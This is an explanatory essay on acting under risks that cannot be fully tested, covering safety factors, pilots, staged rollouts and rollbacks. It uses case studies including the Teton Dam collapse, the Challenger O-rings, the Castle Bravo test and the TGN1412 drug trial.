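# Pilots, staged rollout and safety margins for risks that cannot be fully tested

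## Untestable risks and ways to act under them

Institutions sometimes have to make a decision they cannot test at full scale, because a complete test would be the event itself. Before the reservoir behind a new dam is first filled, for example, engineers can drill into the rock, test soil samples and study models in a laboratory, but only a full reservoir puts the full pressure of the water on the finished dam. The Bureau of Reclamation, the US federal agency that built many of the large dams in the western states, at times openly treated the first filling as the test. According to *Fontenelle Dam, Ririe Dam, and Teton Dam*, an engineering history that draws on the agency's records and interviews with former staff, some designers in the 1940s and 1950s left the sealing of the foundation rock out of their plans. They preferred to see how the dam behaved as the reservoir filled, and to improve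 the foundation afterwards.

Two of the agency's dams came through that test very differently. Fontenelle Dam in Wyoming began to fill in 1964 and soon leaked. In September 1965 seeping water carried away a large piece of the embankment, and the operators opened every outlet they had. The reservoir fell by nearly four feet a day until the erosion stopped, and the dam survived. Teton Dam in Idaho began its first filling in October 1975, before the builders had finished its outlets, and collapsed on June 5, 1976. The flood displaced 25,000 people, did about $400 million of damage and killed 11. (The official inquiry, by the Independent Panel to Review Cause of Teton Dam Failure, in *Failure of Teton Dam* (1976), put the deaths at 14.)

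An untestable risk is a possible harm that no trial can fully check before someone has to make the real decision. A decision is one-shot if, once it fails, nobody can undo the failure or try again. Both dams carried an untestable risk when they first filled, but filling Fontenelle was not a one-shot decision, because the operators could let the water out again, rebuild the damaged part and grout the foundation. Institutions can quite often keep a decision from being one-shot, even though they can seldom make an untestable risk testable.

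### Why a full test may be impossible

With a dam, the trial and the event are the same thing. This is also true, on a far larger scale, of solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, for instance with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. In a passage in The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’*, the philosopher Martin Bunzl contrasts it with medicine. A doctor can try a vaccine on one person without putting everyone else at risk, but nobody can build a scale model of the atmosphere or enclose part of it. Some climate modellers disagree, and the simulations in *Can we test geoengineering?* suggest that deployment below full scale could meaningfully test the climate's response within a decade. Even if they are right, such a trial would test the models used to predict the full-scale effect, and the final step to full scale would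 still rely on those models.

In other cases a trial is easy to run, but the harm appears long after it ends. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates dangerous technologies, the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) note that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and that evidence against lead and asbestos took longer still. Nuclear waste is a more extreme case, because its stores have to hold for up to 10,000 years and the industry has little more than fifty years of experience, as the philosopher of technology van de Poel (2015) notes in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. Delay also makes harm harder to correct. Van de Poel builds on a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980, now called the control dilemma. People do not know a technology's effects while it is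 young enough to change, and by the time they do, it is often too entrenched.

Tests can also fail because an effect is too rare to detect. In *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg gave the example of mutations in mice after a very low radiation dose of 100 millirems. If the dose causes mutations at all, they are so rare that a researcher would have to examine many millions of mice to demonstrate the effect with 95 percent confidence. The same arithmetic applies to accidents. If a nuclear reactor has a probability p of melting down in any one year, the chance of n reactor-years without a meltdown is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). When Weinberg wrote, in the 1980s, the world's light-water reactors had run for about 1,500 reactor-years since the Three Mile Island accident without another meltdown. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of that record would have been 22 percent,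 so it was only weak evidence against such a rate. Ruling out a rate of p with 95 percent confidence takes about 3/p reactor-years without a meltdown, because e^(−3) is about 5 percent. For a rate of 1 in 3,000, that is 9,000 reactor-years, and the only way to accumulate them is to run real reactors near towns.

Finally, even a feasible, quick and large trial may take place under the wrong conditions. Weinberg's mouse experiment would not show what the same dose does to people. Google's *Canarying Releases* says that test environments never match the live service completely, and that some performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. Unlike machines, people may also change their behaviour in response to what is being tested. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Hansson (2006) cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later. A brake test on a closed track,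 with a driver following instructions, would have missed this.

### Four practices

Institutions have acted despite these limits, and their record is better than one might fear. Morone and Woodhouse studied five hazards, from toxic chemicals to the greenhouse effect. They came to think the American regulatory process was surprisingly intelligent, though they had started with the common assumption that regulators had done badly. Regulators limited the damage an error could do, erred on the side of caution, tested what they could, set priorities and learned from mistakes. Morone and Woodhouse caution that luck might explain some of the record and that cancers from past exposure could still appear. Four practices of this kind recur across engineering, medicine, public policy and software, and each has a different benefit.

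A safety margin is a gap that a designer deliberately leaves between what she expects and what would cause failure. When engineers write the gap as a ratio, such as strength divided by expected load, they call it a safety factor. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load anyone expects on it. (Hansson uses "margin" only for gaps that engineers add rather than multiply, such as the minimum distance between aircraft; here it covers both.) He also explains why margins particularly suit untestable risks. Engineers could in principle estimate the probability of some failures, such as those caused by an unusually heavy load. Other failures come from an error in the theory or the calculation itself, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong. A margin offers some protection against both kinds of failure, without anyone having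 to estimate the chance of error first.

A pilot is a limited trial run to learn whether a full programme should go ahead. Its results help only if someone acts on them well. Before the Bureau built Teton Dam, it ran a pilot of its grouting, the pumping of cement into cracks in the rock, on one side of the valley. The upper 70 feet of rock turned out to be so porous that sealing it all was too expensive. The Independent Panel later judged that this pilot had indicated the difficulties to come. The designers responded with a cheaper substitute, a deep, narrow trench filled with windblown silt, which erodes easily. The fatal erosion began in the trench on the other side of the valley.

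A staged rollout releases a change to a growing share of people, machines or places, with a check that the change must pass before each increase. If the change is faulty, fewer people meet the fault before somebody notices. Technology companies routinely work this way, usually with a random selection of customers at each stage, as Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) describe in *Balancing Risk and Reward*. They note that it also delays the benefits of every sound change. A staged rollout needs an institution that is prepared to stop when a check fails. After the Teton Dam disaster, Harold Arthur, the Bureau of Reclamation's director of design and construction, conceded to a congressional subcommittee that the Bureau had often stopped projects before construction but had never stopped a dam once construction was under way.

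A decision is reversible if the institution can undo it at a cost that is small compared with the harm avoided. A rollback is the return of a system to its earlier state after a change goes wrong. The outlets at Fontenelle made this possible by letting operators lower the reservoir, but a rollback has to work faster than the failure develops. At Teton, the first signs of distress on the last morning appeared at about 7:00, and the dam had breached by 11:30. At the rate the operators managed at Fontenelle, the reservoir would have dropped by less than a foot in that time. Teton's outlets were unfinished, but outlets that could lower the reservoir at that rate would have helped only if an earlier warning had led someone to open them.

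### The arithmetic of staging

A small first stage limits the harm from a fault because the damage is proportional to the traffic exposed to it. In an example from Google's engineers, a new version of a program fails on 20 percent of the requests it handles. If it receives 5 percent of the traffic, only 1 percent of all requests fail. This figure covers only the first stage and excludes the harm done if nobody notices the fault and the rollout continues.

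To include that, let L be the loss that a flawed change would cause at full release, and f the share of people in the first stage. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the stage reveals a flaw that is there, in time to stop. The first stage costs fL in any case. With probability 1 − d the flaw then passes the gate, and the remaining share of people, 1 − f, suffer it too. The expected loss is therefore

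L[f + (1 − f)(1 − d)]

which equals L[1 − d(1 − f)]. Staging thus saves a fraction d(1 − f) of the loss, and for a small first stage this is nearly d itself.

A small first stage does little to reduce the expected loss unless it is likely to reveal the problem. With a first stage of 1 percent and a detection probability of 0.9, about 11 percent of the expected loss remains. If the detection probability is 0.1, about 90 percent remains, and cutting the stage to a tenth of its size would make almost no difference.

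The filling of Teton Dam fits this pattern. According to *The Teton Dam Failure*, the water rose about 0.3 feet a day from January to early April 1976, 1.9 feet a day from then until June, and 2.3 feet a day in the last five days. The Independent Panel thought a slower filling would have only delayed a similar failure. It also found that the dam had too few instruments to keep the engineer in charge fully informed about changes inside it, so even a slow filling would have had a low chance of revealing a problem.

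There is also a trade-off between the two quantities, because a smaller stage is less likely to include any case of the harm. Suppose a product has a million users and a flaw that injures one user in 10,000, and assume, generously, that the company recognises the flaw and stops after a single injury. The chance that a stage of n people includes at least one injury is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n, which gives the following results.

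| First stage | People in it | Detection probability | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.63 | 37% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.99 | 6% |
| 20% | 200,000 | nearly 1 | 20% |

Of these four, the 5 percent stage does best. The smallest is too small to reveal the flaw, and the largest reveals it reliably but exposes a fifth of the users. For a rarer harm, the best first stage would be larger.

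Several stages reduce the expected loss more than one does, provided that their gates catch different flaws. Suppose a company releases to 1 percent of users, then to 10 percent, then to everyone, and each gate has an even chance of catching a flaw that reaches it. The expected loss is 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.25, or 28 percent of L, against about 50 percent with the first gate alone. If the second gate only repeats the first one's check, and so misses the same flaws, the figure stays at about 50 percent.

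All of these figures depend on assumptions about the harm and about the institution. Google's engineers say that their own model assumes uniform load, and Li and colleagues assume that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users have. Van de Poel's list of conditions for responsible trials of new technology in society includes monitoring, containment, gradual scaling up and the ability to stop. For the staging formula to hold, six things have to be true:

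- The harm appears at small scale.
- It appears soon enough, before the gate opens.
- It appears visibly, in something that somebody is watching.
- The first stage is survivable, both for the people in it and for the institution.
- The harm grows in proportion to exposure.
- The institution can still stop the expansion when the warning comes.

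## Safety factors in engineering

A safety factor is the ratio of a structure's strength to its expected load. It can protect against a flaw nobody has found, because the spare strength is already in the structure when the first full load arrives. Staging, by contrast, reduces harm only if people learn of a flaw in time to stop.

A safety factor is hard to interpret without knowing which strength and which load it compares. A factor of 3 on the average load can leave a smaller margin than a factor of 1.5 on the worst expected load. A structure can also fail in several ways, and Hansson notes that engineers may set separate factors for permanent deformation and fatigue, which is damage from repeated loading.

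Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, but engineers began to express it as a number only in the nineteenth century. The earliest use of the term "safety factor" in the Oxford English Dictionary is from W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of applied mechanics. In the 1860s the German railway engineer Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

Today a code or regulation usually sets the minimum safety factor. Its writers have to consider how well engineers know the loads and materials, how many people a collapse would hurt, and what the extra strength would cost. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* points out that trees face a similar trade-off. A tree with a large reserve of strength resists storms better, but it may lose light to taller, more slender neighbours.

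Few of these minimum values come from calculating the best trade-off. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, compare them to the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. Two seconds would be too short for people who react slowly, and three are enough. The rule came from practice, though it reflects knowledge of brakes and reaction times and a judgement about how much delay is acceptable.

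### Where the familiar values came from

*The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, finds no single origin for the factor of 1.5 used for aircraft structures. In the 1920s American designers used a nominal factor of 2. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. Engineers had noticed that existing aircraft with an implied factor of about 1.5 were flying safely. American airworthiness rules still require a factor of 1.5 on the limit load, the greatest load that designers expect in service, so a wing with a limit load of 100 tonnes has to bear 150. Various spacecraft have used 1.4.

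Aircraft occasionally exceed their limit loads. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in turbulence well beyond its design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5 g, before the captain regained control. Zipay and colleagues use such cases to illustrate the purpose of the safety factor. The cases are weaker evidence that 1.5 is the right factor, because nobody knows which of the surviving aircraft would have broken up if the factor had been 1.4.

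Building codes often use partial factors, which split the margin between load and strength. As Clausen and Cantwell describe the method, engineers start from deliberately pessimistic values, typically a load that only 5 percent of loads exceed and a strength that 95 percent of samples exceed. They multiply the load by one factor and divide the strength by another. The design passes if

load × load factor ≤ strength ÷ strength factor

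Suppose the pessimistic load is 100, the pessimistic strength is 200, and the factors are 1.5 and 1.2. The engineer multiplies the load by 1.5 to get 150 and divides the strength by 1.2 to get about 167. The design passes because the reduced strength exceeds the increased load. With separate factors, code writers can require more caution about whatever engineers know least well. They can also raise a factor for uncertainty in the model, or for buildings in which many people could be hurt.

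Toxicologists commonly use a safety factor of 100. In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed setting the acceptable daily intake of a food additive, per kilogram of body weight, at one hundredth of a dose that had caused no harm in animals. Toxicologists now commonly explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for people being more sensitive than the test animals, multiplied by another 10 for some people being more sensitive than others. Further factors can allow for short studies or missing data. If animals tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram, dividing by 100 gives a limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, and an extra factor of 5 for a study of only 90 days would reduce the limit to 0.1.

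Nobody can say exactly how much safety the factor of 100 provides, because the relationship between dose and risk at very low doses is always unknown. If risk is proportional to dose, the factor reduces it a hundredfold. Otherwise, the reduction may be larger or smaller. A margin between species can also fail completely when people react in a way that the animals do not. In a 2006 trial, the antibody TGN1412 made volunteers critically ill at a small fraction of a dose that monkeys had tolerated.

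### What the spare strength is for

Hansson, drawing on standard accounts of structural mechanics, lists five sources of failure that safety factors should compensate for:

- loads higher than the designer foresaw
- materials worse than the designer foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- failure mechanisms that nobody knows about
- human error, for example in the design

Of these, engineers can in principle measure only the variation in loads and materials.

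Zipay and colleagues give a much shorter list for aircraft and spacecraft. They say the factor covers unexpected loads above the limit, the bending that such loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analyst assumed but still within tolerance. They insist that it does not cover mistakes in the structural analysis, poor design, variation in materials or manufacturing errors. They regard it as luck if the spare strength saves a part with a misdrilled hole.

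The two lists conflict less than they seem to. Hansson describes the failures that extra strength may prevent, while Zipay and colleagues tell engineers what they may count on the factor to cover. If a designer relies on it to make up for a careless stress calculation, less of the reserve is left for a severe gust. Aerospace engineers therefore account for variation in materials separately, by using statistically conservative strength values, and then apply the factor. A factor of 1.5 protects less against the unknown when engineers have already used part of it to cover known sources of error.

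Extra strength cannot protect against some hazards, and Hansson counts safety factors as only one of four principles of safe design. Engineers also practise inherently safe design, which removes a hazard, for instance by replacing a flammable material with a fireproof one. They build in negative feedback, so that a system shuts itself down when something goes wrong, as a dead man's handle stops a train if the driver falls asleep. Finally, they arrange several independent barriers, so that if one fails the next is still intact. The Titanic's hull had a safety margin, since it could stay afloat with four of its sixteen compartments flooded. Its builders relied so heavily on that margin that they provided lifeboats, the last barrier, for only about half of those on board.

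### Equal factors and unequal risks

Two structures with the same safety factor can have very different chances of failing. To see why, treat strength R and load S as random variables, as textbooks such as TU Delft's *Probabilistic Design* do. The structure fails when S exceeds R. If both are normally distributed and independent, the difference R − S is also normally distributed, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The reliability index β measures how many standard deviations separate the average difference from zero, the point of failure:

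β = (mean R − mean S) / √(var R + var S)

The chance of failure is the area under the normal curve more than β standard deviations below its mean. Every row of this table uses an average strength of 150 and an average load of 100, which gives a safety factor of 1.5. The last column gives the factor that would reduce the chance of failure to 1 in 1,000.

| Standard deviation of strength and of load | Reliability index | Chance of failure | Factor needed for 1 in 1,000 |
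|---|---|---|---|
| 5 each | 7.07 | about 1 in a trillion | 1.2 |
| 15 each | 2.36 | 0.9% | 1.7 |
| 30 each | 1.18 | 12% | 2.3 |

A safety factor of 1.5 is more than enough when there is little variation, but when there is a lot, a structure with the same factor fails about one time in eight.

Partial factors correct for some of this because they start from pessimistic values instead of averages. In the top row, the strength that 95 percent of samples exceed is 142, comfortably above 108, the load that 5 percent exceed. In the middle row, both values are about 125. In the bottom row, the strength is 101 and the load is 149, so the design fails the check even before the engineer applies any factor.

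There is reason to doubt the very small figure in the top row, because it depends on the shape of the distribution seven standard deviations from the average, where no test programme has any data. Hansson notes that there are often too few measurements of material strength to tell one plausible type of distribution from another. The choice of distribution hardly affects the middle of the curve, but it can enormously change the extremes, where structures fail.

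### The case for calculated probabilities

Some engineers conclude from this kind of arithmetic that safety factors should be abandoned. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that because strength and load both vary, their ratio varies too, and no single value of it has engineering significance except as a rough indication of where the distribution lies. It concludes that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety and should replace the safety factor.

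Zentuti, Booker and colleagues (2018) argue in *Probabilistic Structural Integrity* that safety factors, which engineers sometimes call "factors of ignorance", lead to both overbuilding and underbuilding. In one of their examples, a probabilistic analysis of a forged steel foot pedal showed that a section 22 millimetres deep was reliable enough, while a conventional calculation with a safety factor of 3 gave 33 millimetres. The extra depth would use a lot of steel over a long production run, and in an aircraft the added weight would also reduce performance. The money spent on unnecessary strength could also have paid for safety elsewhere.

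Probabilistic methods can also show which inputs matter most, which a single safety factor would not reveal. Zentuti and colleagues report that only a few inputs usually account for most of the variation in a result, so engineers can concentrate their measurements and quality control on those. Typical figures for engineering variables suggest that controlling the loads in service may matter more for reliability than tighter control of materials and manufacturing.

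The main difficulty with probabilistic methods is that they need data. Zentuti and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite the view that engineers should use such methods only when they have all the necessary statistics. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) accept that calculated probabilities are very useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but argue that most applications involve too much uncertainty to calculate an objective probability of failure. They therefore treat probabilistic design and safety factors as complementary, and consider safety factors indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

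Suppose a designer has calculated the chance of failure in the top row, 1 in a trillion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the theory behind the calculation is wrong and the average strength is really 100 instead of 150. If the theory is wrong, the structure fails half the time. The overall chance of failure is then about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from a possibility the calculation left out.

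Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 protects against errors in the theory, although by the designer's calculation it wastes money. If the theory overstates the strength of the heavier structure by the same proportion, the structure's average strength is really 133, and it fails only about once in a million times. The overall chance of failure falls to roughly 1 in a billion. Hansson makes the same point with a ship that is unsinkable according to a convincing calculation. By that calculation, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, but he thinks a good engineer should install them anyway because the calculation may be wrong.

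Defenders of probabilistic design can rightly reply that, in principle, the 1 in 1,000 belongs in the calculation. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, says that the Bayesian approach, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, should be able to handle every uncertainty involved. He adds that engineers in practice still use other safety concepts too, such as designing for robustness. But the 1 in 1,000 would usually be a guess. A larger safety factor helps even if nobody makes that guess, though someone still has to judge whether the help is worth the cost. Choosing a factor of 2 over 3 involves a similar guess that nobody writes down.

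The answer therefore depends on the likely causes of failure. A manufacturer of foot pedals can break hundreds of them, measure how hard drivers press, and calculate the risk of failure. For a new kind of structure, the largest risk may be that the designers have misunderstood how it fails, an error they could not discover by collecting more data on its materials.

### The Challenger's O-rings

People can also calculate a safety factor that does not exist. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Space Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters against hot gas, but on several flights the gas had eroded some of the rings. On flight 51-C, the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. NASA officials reviewing whether Challenger was safe to launch concluded from these two figures that there was "a safety factor of three". When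 Challenger launched in January 1986, a booster joint failed and all seven crew members died.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman called this a strange use of the term "safety factor". He imagined a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge has not collapsed, but it does not have a safety factor of three, because the design did not allow for any crack. The O-rings were likewise never supposed to erode. A safety factor compares what designers expect with what would cause failure, and the designers expected no erosion. Once the rings began to erode, that expectation was wrong, and nobody understood the process well enough to replace it with a better one.

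Engineers had a formula for predicting the erosion. Feynman noted that part of it came from fitting a curve to data on a similar material, and that some data points were twice the value of the curve and others half. Erosion twice as deep as predicted would therefore have been unsurprising, even without the uncertainty about the strength of the gas jet. Erosion also varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, for reasons nobody understood.

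Feynman found a slower loss of margin in the Shuttle's main engines. Originally, NASA could certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice as long without failing. By the time of the accident, NASA had set the limit for certain turbine blades at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the same time at which engineers had first found cracks, so the safety factor had shrunk from 2 to 1. Later tests produced cracks after only 1,150 seconds. Some people defended the rule by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspections to catch them, but asked how well anyone knew this.

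### Castle Bravo and the limits of a margin

Scientists at Los Alamos underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, by a factor of more than two. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. The same laboratory had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

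Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the usual explanation false. According to that explanation, the designers failed to realise that lithium-7, the heavier of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would also produce tritium and so add to the explosion. The reaction was indeed poorly understood, and the estimate of how readily it occurs rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But in simulations with modern Los Alamos codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and a separate check with codes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculation, perhaps in how it described the behaviour of materials under extreme conditions, but they think the real cause may never be fully understood.

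The planners had nonetheless allowed for a yield this large. According to *Castle Bravo* (2013), a history of the test based largely on official records, their policy was to protect equipment against the most probable yield and people against the maximum possible one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, was more cautious and based aircraft distances and other safety measures on his own estimate of the maximum, which was above 15 megatons. This may have prevented immediate deaths.

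This margin worked even though nobody knew what error it was covering. A missing reaction and a mistake about materials would both have produced a bigger explosion, and distance protects people nearby from a bigger explosion whatever its cause. A margin can cover unknown causes of error if they all act through the quantity it allows for, and if it is larger than the error. If engineers have matched it to the measured spread of loads and strengths, or have already used it to excuse known defects, it covers only known variation at best.

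The planners had much less protection against fallout. They expected harmful fallout only within a wedge that began 15 miles wide at the test site and widened at an angle of 30 degrees, and they made sure it contained no inhabited islands. The important high-altitude winds differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, well within the normal forecasting error. The cloud was also far wider than the start of the wedge. Even Castle Union, a later test of about 7 megatons, produced a cloud 45 miles across within ten minutes. Fallout from Bravo landed on several inhabited atolls. A person who remained on one of them, Rongelap, would have received an external dose of about 180 roentgens. *Castle Series, 1954* (Martin and Rowland, 1982) reports that the task force's limit for its own staff was 3.9 roentgens in 13 weeks. The task force issued waivers that allowed some people up to 7.8 roentgens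 so that it could complete the remaining tests.

*Castle Bravo* argues that these atolls would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because the size of the cloud depends only weakly on yield. The Union test supports this, since it also contaminated Rongelap. The dose there was only about a fiftieth of Bravo's, but the difference cannot show how much of Bravo's dose was due to its unexpected yield. Union exploded on a barge in deep water, which produces less heavy debris than an explosion on a reef. In any case, a wider margin for the yield alone would not have kept the fallout away.

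The Americans had been more careful before the 10.4-megaton Mike test in 1952. They knew almost nothing about fallout from explosions of that size, so they moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. No fallout above the background level reached Ujelang, but the evacuation would have protected its people even if the forecasts of the yield, the wind and the cloud had all been wrong. Before Bravo, the task force relied on its forecasts and left the people of Rongelap at home.

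## First doses and escalation in clinical trials

Drug developers use both a safety margin and a staged rollout when they test a new drug on people. They usually start by giving a few volunteers a dose well below one that did not harm animals. If nothing goes wrong, they move on to higher doses, then to hundreds of patients and eventually to thousands.

Researchers first test a drug in animals, where they can use doses that nobody could ethically give to people and can examine every organ afterwards. But animal studies miss harms that occur only in humans or that appear after the study ends. In phase 1, developers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what doses people tolerate and how quickly the body clears the drug. In phase 2, they look for a useful dose and signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. In phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo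 or an existing treatment, often in several thousand patients. After approval, doctors report suspected side effects and researchers search medical records for patterns. The phases normally follow one another, though developers may overlap them in an emergency.

The number of people in a phase limits how rare a harm it can reveal. If none of n people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the same arithmetic applies to reactor accidents. The phase sizes in this table are only examples.

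| Stage | People who take the drug | Highest plausible rate if nobody is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 50 | 6% |
| Phase 2 | 300 | 1% |
| Phase 3 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| After approval | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |

The last row is optimistic, because it assumes that doctors recognise and report every case.

### Two ways to choose the first dose

The traditional method starts from the highest dose at which researchers saw no harm in animals, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. Small animals usually tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than people do, so developers convert the NOAEL to a human equivalent dose, generally by body surface area. They then divide that dose by a safety factor of at least 10.

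*Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of the oligomer modulator anle138b*, a report on the first human trial of a possible treatment for Parkinson's disease, gives a typical calculation. The NOAEL was 50 mg/kg a day in rats and 125 mg/kg in monkeys. Dividing the rats' dose by 6.2 and the monkeys' by 3.1 gave human equivalents of about 8 and 40 mg/kg. The developers divided the lower figure by 10, which gave 0.8 mg/kg, or about 50 mg for a 60 kg person.

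Most developers seem to follow the tenfold rule. In *Translatability of preclinical to early clinical tolerable and pharmacologically active dose ranges*, a review of drugs that act on the brain, 22 of 25 clinical studies started at about a tenth of the human equivalent of the NOAEL or lower. Two of the three exceptions tested drugs that act like cannabis, with starting doses only 1.8 and 5.3 times below the NOAEL equivalent. Their investigators thought this was safe because the animals had shown only a brief effect on blood pressure that was specific to the species and easy to monitor.

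Jennifer Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, asked why a trial should start with the highest dose its designers think is safe rather than the lowest dose they think is active. To find that lower dose, the MABEL, researchers measure how strongly the drug binds to its target and what concentration affects human cells. They then calculate the dose that would produce that concentration in a person, allowing for how long the effect will last. If the drug seems especially risky, they can also apply a safety factor.

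Sims recommended calculating both doses. The developers of ERY974, a cancer antibody, did this and got similar results. According to *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974*, the MABEL method gave 4.9 nanograms per kilogram and the NOAEL method gave 3.2, so they started at 3. For an earlier antibody, TGN1412, the two methods gave doses that differed more than a thousandfold.

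### The TGN1412 trial

TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 as a possible treatment for autoimmune diseases and leukaemia. It attaches to CD28, a receptor on T cells, and activates the cells even without the signal they normally also need from the T-cell receptor. Based on animal experiments, the company expected it to stimulate mainly regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) calls this selectivity surprising, because most T cells carry CD28. The working party thought that the failure to investigate it properly might be the root cause of what followed.

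Monkeys tolerated 50 mg/kg of TGN1412. Sims described how the company calculated its first human dose from that dose, and what the MABEL method would have given instead.

| Step | Dose in mg/kg |
|---|---|
| NOAEL in monkeys | 50 |
| Human equivalent | 16 |
| After the usual safety factor of 10 | 1.6 |
| First dose the company chose | 0.1 |
| MABEL, from an experiment on human T cells | about 0.003 |
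| MABEL, from receptor binding | about 0.001 |

The company was more cautious than the usual method required. Its first dose was 160 times below the human equivalent of the NOAEL, and 500 times below the dose the monkeys had received.

The binding calculation shows how strong that dose really was. In a man of 70 kg, 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg of antibody. Spread through 2.5 litres of plasma, it has a concentration C of 18.7 nanomoles per litre. The share of receptors that the antibody occupies is roughly

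C / (C + K)

where K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them, here 1.88. The first dose would therefore occupy about 90 percent of the CD28 receptors. Sims considered that level potentially suitable for a drug that blocks a receptor, but thought less than 10 percent more appropriate for one that activates CD28. That meant a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg. The other estimate came from the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived, which had made human T cells multiply at a concentration equivalent to about 0.003 mg/kg.

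Sims made these calculations after the trial, when everyone knew which method had failed. But the calculations required only the binding strength, some cell counts and a published experiment from 2003.

On March 13, 2006, eight healthy men took part in the trial at a private unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received TGN1412 and two a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the six given the drug had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes, as their immune cells released a flood of signalling proteins called cytokines. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

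### Why the margin failed

The monkeys were a poor guide because the drug made their T cells multiply, as expected, but did not cause a dangerous release of cytokines. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* attributes the men's reaction to CD4+ effector memory T cells. Monkeys have these cells too, but theirs lack the CD28 that the antibody activates. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, scientists took six years to work out why the earlier tests had missed the danger. The explanation may still be incomplete, since *Living in LALA land?* argues that researchers underestimated the role of another part of the antibody, its Fc region.

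If the relevant cells in monkeys lack the target, the monkeys' tolerance is almost no evidence about the danger to people. If the monkeys had tolerated 500 mg/kg, the same calculation with the same 160-fold margin would have produced a first dose of 1 mg/kg, ten times higher and no safer. A large enough safety factor can correct for people being more sensitive than animals, but nobody could have chosen the right factor here from the monkey data, because the data did not show how much the two species differed.

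The monkeys' cytokine levels had risen moderately. One lesson of the trial, according to Attarwala (2010) in *TGN1412*, is that even this weak warning should have prompted more caution.

A lower first dose would not by itself have made the trial safe. Sims pointed out that even if a trial starts below the MABEL, later doses must reach the range in which the drug acts. From 0.001 mg/kg, three fivefold increases would have brought the volunteers to 0.125 mg/kg, slightly more than the dose that nearly killed the six men. Starting low helps only if a lower dose causes a milder reaction and the investigators notice it. In later trials in Russia, investigators started the same antibody, renamed TAB08, at 0.0001 mg/kg. Volunteers tolerated gradual increases to 0.007 mg/kg without a cytokine storm.

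### Ten minutes between volunteers

The London trial was planned in stages. Four groups of eight would be treated at doses of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 mg/kg, with at least 14 days of observation before each increase. This staging protected the 18 men who would have received higher doses, because the trial stopped after the first group.

The TGN1412 trial had no effective safety check between doses within the first group. According to the Royal Statistical Society's timetable, the first man received the drug at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00, with 10 minutes between infusions. Suntharalingam and colleagues report that headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. The first man was therefore unlikely to complain before 8:50, and by then the staff had given the drug, or were about to give it, to four others.

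In the staging formula, the first man was a stage of one sixth of the group, but the probability of detecting the danger before the others were dosed was close to zero, so almost the whole expected loss remained. If the staff had waited a day, they would almost certainly have noticed the danger, and the other five men would have been spared. A shorter wait might also have worked, although investigators could easily have dismissed an early headache. The staff could not rely on blood tests for an earlier warning because an outside laboratory was analysing the samples.

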